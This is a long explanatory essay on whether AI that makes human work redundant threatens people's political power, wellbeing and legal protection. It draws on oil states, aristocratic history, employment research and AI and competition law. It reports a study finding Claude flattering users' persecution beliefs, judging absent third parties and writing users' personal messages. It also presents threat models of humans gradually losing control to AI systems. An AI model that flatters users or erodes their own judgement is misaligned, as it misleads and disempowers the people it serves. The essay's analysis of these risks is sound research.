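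| | Before AI replaces most workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 70 | 10 |
| Revenue from companies | 30 | 90 |
| Net gain from schools that cost 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Net gain from power lines that cost 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Wage tax lost if a strike halves the year's wages | 35 | 5 |

The government would not necessarily be poorer. If AI made the economy three times as large, total revenue might be 300 units, with 30 from wages. The government could then easily afford better schools than before, but it would no longer earn back what it spent on them.

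The example leaves out votes. Drago and Laine themselves say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people both because they bring in money and because they can remove those in charge through elections or revolt. Only the money changes in the table. A government that needs votes may well build schools at a loss, just as governments now pay for the care of people who will never work again.

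Drago and Laine doubt that a government's good intentions would be enough to keep it investing in its people, because states have to compete with each other. They cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons shaped ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield and rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies, so power spread more widely. Liberal democracies may have done well in recent centuries partly because free and educated people made them rich and strong. If machines became a better source of wealth and military strength, a country that spent heavily on its people could fall behind one that did not.

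### What oil states show

Oil states are the best available test of this argument, and their records vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource revenues of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each country the same autocrat had held power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers share oil wealth when they have reason to fear a revolt.

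An autocrat who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them if they can threaten his rule, but AI could weaken that threat. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress further unrest. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them once the danger has passed.

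Norway is the most hopeful case. It has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest, best educated and richest in the world. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had a capable civil service, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, a well-run democracy has a good chance of surviving a large new source of wealth that does not depend on its people's work. Drago and Laine accept this but think few countries could do the same, because few are governed as well as Norway and political freedom has been declining worldwide for years.

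Norway is still a mild test, because oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its state revenue. In the worked example, companies supply 90 per cent, which is more than the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. Oil also replaces people only as a source of money, so Norway still needs human judges, police officers and soldiers, whom AI might replace. AI will not run out, but oil will run out or lose its value, so oil-dependent governments have a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do so, and has eased some restrictions on women at the same time.

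In other respects the comparison may be too gloomy. A small group can seize an oil field and sell the oil abroad, whereas AI might be cheap enough for many firms and households to run their own. Bad government may also partly cause dependence on oil, as well as result from it, since badly governed countries develop few other industries.

### Who would gain the power?

People could lose power to the owners of AI or to the AI systems themselves. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, focuses on the owners and calls the problem "Humans vs Humans". He explores a worst case that he regards as possible rather than likely.

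In Carvalho's scenario, the US government wants to stay ahead of China, so it exempts a few AI companies from ordinary rules, helps finance them and shields them from competition. Their customers become dependent on them. Suppose the accountancy office has dismissed its bookkeepers and rebuilt its work around one company's AI. The supplier can double its price, because the office can't go back to its old way of working. The supplier could also cut off a firm that displeased it, or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The power to stop work would pass from workers to the companies that replaced them. Governments would have to bargain with these companies over taxes, because wage tax revenue would be falling just as more people needed support.

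Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone could run would greatly weaken this kind of monopoly. But the rich might stop needing everyone else even if a thousand companies sold AI. A feudal lord was far more powerful than his peasants, but he still relied on them for food, and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family needs workers to make the cars and customers to buy them, and it pays tax at several stages. If the factory switched to making robots that farmed, cooked and built for the family, the family would need neither workers nor customers, and there would be no sales to tax.

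A single family could hardly make its own computer chips and mine its own metals, so complete independence is far-fetched. A small group of owners who traded with each other is easier to imagine, and Carvalho also mentions this possibility. He points out that European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Owners with automated factories and guards would have less reason to make such concessions.

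Drago and Laine add that newcomers would find it harder to challenge the owners. A rich investor today has to find talented people and persuade them to work for her, and some refuse or start a rival firm. If she could buy any number of copies of an equally talented AI, she would not need to persuade anyone. People without capital would lose the main way they now gain influence, and the families who were rich when AI replaced labour might stay on top for generations.

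The owners might eventually lose control as well. Suppose an investor lets an AI system manage her money. She can overrule it, but she loses money each time, so she eventually stops. The system invests in companies whose own AI managers make decisions faster than anyone can follow. She is rich and legally in charge, but she doesn't know how her money is being used or why. Kulveit and colleagues think whole economies could gradually end up in this state, and compare the people in them to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they don't understand or influence.

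Competition law or wider share ownership could help if a few people held too much power. Neither would help much if millions of small shareholders had handed their decisions to machines. Governments might then have to limit what AI may decide. A dismissed bookkeeper who owned no shares would lose influence in both cases.

### What happens inside institutions

AI could also weaken people's control from within courts, universities and newsrooms, long before anyone builds a robot army. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that this happens when such organisations use AI as its designers intended. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field, such as medicine or journalism. People have to learn these norms from each other, apply them and sometimes argue about them.

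They think AI interferes with all of this. An institution that gives an experienced employee's work to software doesn't train a successor, much as an accountancy firm that automates junior work doesn't train future checkers. Carvalho describes how such a loss could reinforce itself. A student who reads that AI writes better code than 85 per cent of programmers may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the AI will outperform 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved.

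Handing decisions to AI also hides the reasons for them. If an insurer's AI rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that she has to pay, and perhaps no employee knows enough about the rule it applied to question it. Institutions also lose people who might refuse to follow a bad rule. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a false warning of American missiles in 1983 and did not pass it on, although his orders required him to.

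They also argue that AI isolates people by replacing the contact through which colleagues learn to trust each other. In a survey they cite, 42 per cent of workers who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague considered that colleague less trustworthy afterwards. This is weak evidence of isolation, since careless work probably damaged reputations before AI too.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, so the alternative to imperfect AI advice is often no advice. Paul Horwitz reviews the exchange in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He finds Perlman's question fair but slightly beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are interested in how institutions work as communities as well as in the services they provide. He adds that trust in institutions was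 collapsing well before AI, and compares AI to fuel poured on a house that is already burning.

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes well beyond their evidence. They say themselves that research on how AI affects people's skills is at an early stage. Part of their case also rests on AI making frequent mistakes and rarely producing original ideas, and that part weakens as AI improves. But better AI would worsen the loss of human practice and judgement, because people would have less reason to do the work themselves.

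### Votes and property

An obvious objection is that people have rights whether or not anyone needs their work. Millions of pensioners, for example, no longer work but have kept an income and a great deal of political power. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. He considers the system unaffordable in its present form, but thinks politicians cannot dismantle it.

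Pensioners can rely on workers, who pay for their benefits, have parents of that age and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, people without jobs would have no such group to rely on. Votes also count only if the loser of an election leaves office. Today, a president who wants to ignore a result needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to help him, and many of them may refuse. If machines did those jobs and obeyed him, he would need far fewer people. Replacing soldiers and election officials is therefore a more direct threat to democracy than replacing bookkeepers.

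People could also keep some influence as owners. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they would all profit from the machines and could vote at shareholders' meetings. But many people own little or nothing, and even those who keep what they have can end up with a smaller share of total wealth. Suppose the dismissed bookkeeper and an investment fund each own $100,000 in shares that earn 10 per cent a year. She lives on her $10,000 a year, while the fund reinvests everything. After 20 years she still has $100,000 but the fund has about $673,000, so her part of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 13 per cent.

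Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. Many of the aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so this historical parallel supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

### Would narrower measures work better?

*The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a 2025 forum post written in about an hour and a half, agrees that a small group could gain far too much power, but doubts that redundancy would leave all humans powerless or cause mass deaths. Its writer is more worried about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. For those who do fear redundancy, the post recommends a few specific measures over broad efforts to spread AI through the economy or keep people economically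 useful.

One proposal would require AI companies to let other firms retrain their models, with safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Customers could then choose a version that served their interests rather than the original developer's. Another would give every person an AI representative to advise them and act on their behalf. It might warn a shareholder that managers were escaping the owners' control, or a voter that a new law would weaken elections. The writer also wants companies to release new models often and demonstrate what they can do, so that people understand what is happening while they still have bargaining power.

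Readers of the post raised serious doubts about AI representatives. One asked what a representative could do for a labourer who had been replaced by robots and had nothing left to bargain with. Another pointed out that governments and companies would have representatives too, and that a citizen with one modest AI system might face a government running tens of thousands of better ones. A third reader was more hopeful, because governments, companies and parties compete with each other and some of them would want the public on their side.

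Laine, who also replied, welcomed both retrainable models and AI that serves individual users, but still thought it plausible that most people, or even everyone, could lose power. The proposals are compatible with his argument, because a good adviser can help a person use her vote, savings or legal rights but cannot replace them once those stop working. AI representatives would therefore have to become available early, and would probably work best alongside measures that protect elections and courts.

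Kulveit and colleagues favour broader measures, including required human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because firms would try to get around them and countries that adopted them could lose out to those that did not. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Narrower measures might be easier to enact, but a government that required retrainable models would face some of the same resistance from companies.

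### Evidence from actual AI use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment. They looked for exchanges that could lead a user to form a distorted view of reality, make value judgements that were not really her own or act against her values. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

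Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. They were much more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Such cases became more common over time. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, even one severe case in 2,000 would mean 50,000 a day.

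The study measured the potential for disempowerment, not actual harm. A user may ignore bad advice or check it with a friend. Friends and newspapers can distort people's judgement too, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether users would be better off without AI. The increase might reflect changes in who uses Claude and what they discuss, as well as changes in Claude.

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied whether individuals think and act for themselves, not whether society needs them. Someone who lets Claude write a difficult message to her partner gives up a personal decision, but her employer still needs her and her vote still counts. Conversely, a government could stop depending on its taxpayers even if every conversation with AI were harmless. The study therefore supports concern about personal agency but provides little evidence about whether redundant people would lose political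 power.

Testing that would require different data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and what part they play in lawmaking and policing. Drago and Laine would also track where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose steeply while taxes on wages shrank, it would be an early sign that governments were depending less on their people.

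## Would redundancy be bad if everyone were provided for?

Suppose the dismissed bookkeeper receives her old salary for life, nobody can stop the payments, and her vote still counts. She may still miss the work or miss being useful to other people. The evidence suggests that people can live well without a job if they chose to leave it, but often suffer if someone else made the choice. This is a good reason to give people a say in how they leave work, but a much weaker reason to stop machines from doing that work.

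Almost all of this evidence concerns what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, the loss of paid work. A bookkeeper without a job can still coach a football team or look after her father and know that she makes a difference. Under deep redundancy, machines would do those things better too.

### What a job provides besides money

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that jobs have five benefits besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money and cannot plan ahead. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who do not work or do not need to, cites an Australian study that compared the two theories. Financial strain was the best predictor of how unemployed people felt. Status,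 structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not. Other research found that unemployed Europeans often see friends and family as much as employed people do.

Work also exercises the mind. Economists who compared countries with different retirement policies found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of work separately from those of income. They divided 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh into three groups. One received paid work, another received about the same amount in cash, and a control group received neither. Work improved psychological and social wellbeing far more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to carry on for a while without pay. According to the working-paper version, cash alone brought no improvement,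 and the benefits of work went mainly to men. But the refugees could not legally take formal jobs or travel freely, so the experiment often compared work with having nothing to do, whereas a bookkeeper with a full salary and no work would have many more ways to spend the week.

Lottery winners do have such options, and most of them keep working. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues cite, between 85 and 89 per cent did so, although many Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000, which would not replace a lifetime's salary, so many of those winners still needed to earn. Financial need is a weaker explanation in one of the American studies, where those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

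But people value their jobs very differently. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) considers how much money a worker would need to be as content without her job as with it. Suppose two bookkeepers each earn $40,000 a year, and software could replace either of them for $5,000 a year, saving $35,000. One finds the work tedious and would gladly stop for $30,000 a year. Her employer could pay her that and still save $5,000. The other loves the work and would want $55,000, which is more than the software saves. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that someone who values her work this much should keep working, even if she eventually produces nothing of use.

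They think most workers resemble the first bookkeeper, because surveys find that nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide do not feel engaged at work. But a bored employee may value the status and routine her job gives her. In some studies, unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, even though their day-to-day mood is about as good because they have more leisure.

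### Leaving by choice and being pushed out

Researchers cannot easily tell whether unemployment makes people ill or ill people lose their jobs. Studying plant closures helps, because everyone at the plant loses their job, whatever their health. Chan and colleagues cite a study of closures in Denmark, where displaced workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. Denmark's generous welfare state did not prevent this harm, though it may have reduced it. In another study, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work.

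Retired people do not work either, and more than 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that about 70 per cent felt much the same as before, 25 per cent felt worse for a time and then recovered, and 5 per cent felt steadily better. The study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, which may make retirement look better than it is.

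Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference in wellbeing between retired and unemployed people. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they had to stop working, and their wellbeing declines much as it does after a job loss. Poor health is a common reason for stopping, but the gap between these retirees and those who chose to stop remains when researchers adjust for health and income. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, below even those who had to work but would rather have been at home.

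Unemployment also hurts because other people expect the unemployed to work. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age and began to count as retired, they became more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the early retirement age.

### If nobody had a job

That expectation might fade if nearly everyone stopped working. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner, others in their household or people of the same sex in their region are also out of work. Attitudes can also change a great deal. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that poor farming families once needed their children's labour, and that rich societies now consider child labour wrong. But children expect to become useful when they grow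 up, and most have parents who love them regardless.

Losing a job is not always easier where many others are unemployed. In the Danish study, it raised the risk of death more in such places, perhaps because new jobs were harder to find. Automation will probably affect some occupations years before others, so a bookkeeper who loses her job early would live among people who still work and who may think less of her for not working.

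The happiest groups in the review are imperfect evidence of how people would fare in a world without work. Retirees live in a society that depends on other people's work, and they can feel that they have earned their rest. Many citizens of the Gulf states had well-paid, undemanding government jobs, so their happiness shows that people can enjoy light work but not that they can do without it. Nobody has studied a rich society that did not need its people's labour, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence reflects the norms of industrial countries.

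Their finding about choice also suggests that if machines took every job, people might react more like the laid-off Danes than like contented retirees, because nobody would have chosen to stop. A government could reduce this risk by letting people retire early or cut their hours before their jobs disappeared. It could also support voluntary work. Some studies of older adults find benefits from just one or two hours of volunteering a week, so people may need far less purposeful activity than a full-time job provides.

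### The case for losing most work

The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of most work, by which he means anything people do for economic reward. He accepts that many people enjoy their work, but *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) argues that the labour market as a whole is bad for most workers and getting worse. In his view, employers have arbitrary power over their staff, jobs are insecure, pay is unequal, and people spend much of their free time making themselves employable. It makes sense for each person to take a job, but few would choose the overall result.

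Governments could respond by reforming work. In *The Case Against Work* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Danaher accepts that such reform is conceivable, so he also needs to show that life without work would be better than life with good work.

Danaher sees what he calls a paradox here. Machines capable of replacing most workers would probably also take over scientific research and the relief of suffering, which people might have hoped to pursue in their free time. He argues that people should leave such goals to the machines and devote themselves to family, friends and games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. He adds that a game serves no larger purpose, though the friendships and skills people gain from it are real.

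This life might be a good one. A furniture maker, for example, now has to work quickly enough to make a living, so she uses cheaper joints than she would like. With a secure income, she could spend a year on one chair. Her work would be a kind of game, because machines would make good chairs for everyone else, but her skill would be as real as before and she could develop it further.

Some critics find such a life impoverished, but Danaher replies that people may have a moral duty to step aside. He argues that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, nobody should insist on driving just because they find it fulfilling. He also rejects the fear that people would become idle, partly because participants in basic income trials did not. However, most of those trials were temporary, so participants had good reason to keep their jobs and skills.

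Games can offer structure, company, status and skill, which covers most of Jahoda's list. They are less good at making people feel needed. The furniture maker may be proud of her chair, but everyone would have had a seat without her work.

### Bostrom's deeper problem

Bostrom thinks a richer leisure culture could largely solve the problem of shallow redundancy. Hammerton reports that this culture would teach people to enjoy art, nature, sport, conversation and spiritual life. Deep redundancy is harder to solve because people would have no practical reason to do even the most personal tasks themselves. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI so good at bringing up children that parents would slightly harm a child whenever they did the job themselves.

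In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom compares the things people have to do to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He then asks what could give life value without those necessities. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds the contemplation of beauty, truth and goodness, so that the pleasure has some content. He also includes what he calls artificial purpose, which comes from goals people set themselves, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball using only a club.

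Some purposes would remain real even if machines could do everything, because people often want a particular person to do something. If a bride asks her brother to speak at her wedding, he cannot satisfy her by having an AI write the speech. Traditions may also require people to take part themselves. Bostrom makes a similar point about parents in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025). Even if a robot could replace a father without anyone noticing, the child would lose a relationship with a particular person. Bostrom also expects people to pay more attention to what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors. He compares these values to stars, which are always there but visible only after sunset.

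Whether such a life would be meaningful depends on what meaning requires. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life is one that actually produces something of value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not properly defend this view against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog thinks Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* focuses too much on the values of people who currently debate AI. The reviewer notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger reason for optimism than Bostrom's main arguments.

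Another reason deep redundancy is a poor basis for regulation is that people are useful to others because others have problems, so protecting that usefulness can mean preserving the problems. To preserve a doctor's sense of purpose, a government would have to keep a machine from curing her patients, and some of them would die as a result. Most doctors would surely rather lose their purpose than let that happen. The argument for regulation works better for activities such as parenting, where the relationship is part of what makes them valuable. But parents can keep these activities without a law against the machine, as long as nobody forces them to use it.

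### Barnett and the aristocrats

Being useful also gives people power, and some of the unease about redundancy comes from the prospect of losing it. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, thinks this loss could be acceptable or even good. In an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he compares humanity to the aristocrats who lost power in the Industrial Revolution. Many of them still lived comfortably because the whole economy was growing, and most other people became better off. Similarly, AI systems could gain power while people went on living well. Barnett adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case people should let them pursue their own goals peacefully, as parents do with grown children.

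British records support part of this. In the 1870s, according to The New York Review of Books, some 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses official records of what hereditary peers left when they died, and finds no serious decline in their wealth until the Second World War. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts the average, in today's money, at over £20 million early in the twentieth century, about £5 million after the war, and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. These figures leave out family trusts, so the peers' actual fortunes were larger. British peers lost most of their political power but, on average, stayed among the richest 1 per cent.

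But Britain's aristocrats began with enormous estates. Someone who owns nothing but her ability to work is more like their farm labourers, who would have had little to live on if the landlord no longer needed them. Britain was also unusually gentle with its aristocrats. A reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay that draws a gloomier lesson from the same history, cites the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty, which fared much worse.

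The decline of the aristocracy was good mainly because power passed from a few people to many. If AI made most people redundant and left a few owners in charge, power would move in the opposite direction. If power passed to AI systems instead, Barnett's moral argument would depend on whether those systems have experiences or interests that matter, which nobody knows. If they don't, people would lose power and nobody would gain from it.

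In the same discussion, Ian Turner asks why much more capable AI systems would respect human property. Barnett replies that the law already protects every individual, though each is far weaker than the rest of society. Turner answers that chimpanzees and dolphins could not have set up a legal system to keep people out of their habitats. Laws protect weak individuals today partly because the people who enforce them need the same protection, and AI systems might not need it.

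Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are more optimistic in *Life after work*, published on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They expect people to become a small elite served by trillions of digital workers. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. But Qatari citizens benefit because their state controls the country's wealth and reserves most welfare payments for them. The comparison therefore depends on people keeping control of the state, which critics fear they would lose.

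### Should a state protect work for its own sake?

Some citizens would be miserable without work and others would be delighted. Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin held that a state should not justify its laws by claiming that one way of life is better than another. On this view, a government may not justify a ban on accounting software by claiming that bookkeeping makes life meaningful. Joseph Raz disagreed. He thought people are free only if they have worthwhile options to choose from, and that governments may help provide them. But he pointed out that a government can do this without forcing anyone, for example with subsidies.

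Korinek and Juelfs offer two reasons for encouraging work that do not require the state to rank ways of life. Work may benefit other people, for example by creating friendships or political stability. Workers may also underestimate how much a job does for them. Suppose the bookkeeper's work is worth $2,000 a year to her community beyond what her clients pay for, and $1,000 a year more to her than she realises. In their model, the best policy is to subsidise her work by $3,000 a year. If her commute adds to traffic jams that cost others $2,500 a year, the subsidy falls to $500. The second reason is not entirely neutral, because an official has to decide that she is wrong about her own happiness. Korinek and Juelfs admit that people may find it hard to agree on such benefits, and expect that society could eventually provide them better in other ways.

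A subsidy may not be enough to preserve a way of life that depends on what everyone else does. Some countries close most shops on Sundays so that people have a day off together, which no shop assistant could arrange on her own. A bookkeeper can offer to work for nothing, but she cannot make clients need her once they all have better software. Restricting the software would restore that need. But Sunday closing only makes shoppers wait until Monday, whereas a ban on better medical or safety software could lead to deaths.

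A ban would also change what her work means. If the law were the only reason her clients came to her, she would be overcoming an unnecessary obstacle, as players do in Suits's definition of a game. But players choose their obstacle, and her clients would have to pay for this one whether or not they wanted it.

Many voters might still support such a law. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. If most voters believe this, they can fund apprenticeships, community work and shorter hours, and hire human bookkeepers with their own money. They would need a stronger reason, such as a threat to everyone's political power, to deny better services to people who disagree.

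## Do rules on harm and competition already cover this?

Rules on harm and competition cover only part of the problem. They usually give workers and regulators no grounds to object when accurate, cheap software takes over someone's job. This gap is partly deliberate, because judges have long allowed people to lose their livelihoods to better products. The gap is harder to defend when machines take over public decisions.

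### How rules on harm work

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. It allows high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring, but developers must test these systems, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act sets no special rules for most other software. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones.

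The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The tiers depend on what a system is for, so software that chooses which bookkeepers to dismiss is high-risk, while software that does their work, and so gives their employer a reason to dismiss them, usually isn't.

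*The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) argues that the EU uses the language of rights but mainly wants to manage risks and keep institutions stable. If that is right, mass redundancy should worry EU lawmakers, since sudden unemployment can destabilise a country. The Act counts foreseeable damage to "society as a whole" among the systemic risks of the most powerful models. A regulator might stretch that phrase to cover mass job losses, but the duties would fall on the developers of those models, not on a small firm selling accounting software.

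In the United States, most new AI law comes from the states. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The most prominent laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those that don't. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

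These laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, so a developer could comply with every duty in them while its models replaced an entire occupation. SB 53, for example, covers single incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If AI put a million bookkeepers earning $40,000 a year out of work, they would lose $40 billion a year in wages. That loss would not meet SB 53's threshold, because lost wages are not property damage and dismissals spread over several years are not a single incident.

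Curl and Rozenshtein include economic harm from automation among their six categories of AI harm, but they found few laws about it. Their main example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives artists rights over AI-generated copies of their voices. A singer can use it against a copy of her voice, but not against an AI singer that resembles nobody and takes her audience. Many other states had only recently set up advisory groups. Curl and Rozenshtein think lawmakers will probably keep struggling because they cannot predict which occupations AI will affect next.

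### How competition law works

US federal law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, attempts by one firm to monopolise a market, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. For several decades, courts have mostly judged such cases by consumer welfare, meaning whether a firm's conduct raises prices or reduces output, quality or innovation. A firm does not break these laws by winning most of the market with a better product.

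Competition law also protects workers, but mainly against employers who stop competing for them. In 2022, a US court blocked the publisher Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster, because fewer bidders would have meant lower advances for writers of likely bestsellers. Accountancy firms would also break the law if they agreed not to hire each other's bookkeepers. But if each firm decides separately that it no longer needs bookkeepers, competition law does not require it to keep hiring them.

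California's COMPETE Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's antitrust statute previously applied only to agreements between firms, but the Act extends it to a single firm that monopolises a market, as Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines “Monopolization”* (2026) explains. The Act also forbids "monopsonizing", or abusing power as a dominant buyer, so a dominant employer's treatment of its workers could break the law.

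California's Compete Act names workers among those it protects. Federal antitrust law already protects them, but the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp writes in *What is in California's "Compete Act"?* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) that he knows of no claim that a firm acting alone broke that law by harming workers.

The final Act is much narrower than the original bill, and CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) calls it a hollow victory for some of its biggest proponents. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can sue, so a dismissed worker cannot. Prosecutors must show that a firm has substantial market power and that its conduct has an anticompetitive purpose or effect. The firm can then try to justify its conduct, and if it succeeds, prosecutors must show that it could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way. Firms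 that lawfully gain market power through superior products are not liable.

Hovenkamp uses phone cameras to show why competition law tolerates obsolescence. Adding cameras to phones cut sales of dedicated digital cameras by nearly 90 per cent, but consumers love the combination. He warns that a law against such combinations would hold back innovation. The same reasoning would protect a company that combined accounting software with an AI bookkeeper.

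Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, recommends that competition authorities adopt the precautionary principle, which would let them act against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. An authority might, for example, give more weight to evidence of irreversible harm. This could help it prevent an AI monopoly, but it would still be looking for a threat to competition. Lianos accepts that competition law alone cannot deal with every threat from AI.

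### A worked case

Suppose a US state has 1,000 bookkeepers, who each earn $40,000 a year and together prepare 50,000 sets of accounts. Five rival firms start selling AI agents that do the same work and make mistakes in 1% of accounts, compared with 3% for people. They undercut each other's prices, and within three years 800 bookkeepers lose their jobs.

Harm-based regulation gives the state little reason to act, because clients now receive more accurate accounts. The frontier laws don't apply to the five firms, which built their agents on other companies' models. Competition-based regulation doesn't apply either, because prices have fallen and the firms are competing hard.

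Redundancy-based regulation applies because AI agents have replaced 800 people, but that does not mean the state should ban them. If people prepared all the accounts again, they would make 1,500 mistakes a year, compared with 500 for the agents. A redundancy-based law would let a regulator weigh the extra mistakes and higher prices against the jobs, which laws on harm and competition don't do.

Suppose one vendor buys the other four and doubles its price. Competition law applies, and a court could block the merger or break up the company. Clients would benefit, but bookkeepers might not, because some clients who had gone back to human bookkeepers at the higher price would return to the software once it became cheap again.

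Suppose instead that the five vendors stay independent, but their agents wrongly flag invoices from immigrant-owned suppliers as fraudulent twice as often as those from other suppliers. The immigrant-owned suppliers are paid late, so they may have a discrimination claim. The claim may be hard to prove, partly because researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. If the suppliers win, the vendors must correct the agents and perhaps pay compensation. But the 800 bookkeepers remain out of work, and the corrected agents may win even more customers.

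Finally, suppose the agents are accurate and fair, but the state's audit office buys one too and dismisses its 12 auditors, who checked how officials spent public money. Nobody in government can now explain why the agent flags some payments and not others. The vendors are still competing, so competition law doesn't apply. Harm-based law might apply if a citizen had a right to an explanation, or if someone could show that the agent had missed a fraud. A redundancy-based rule could apply as soon as the auditors left.

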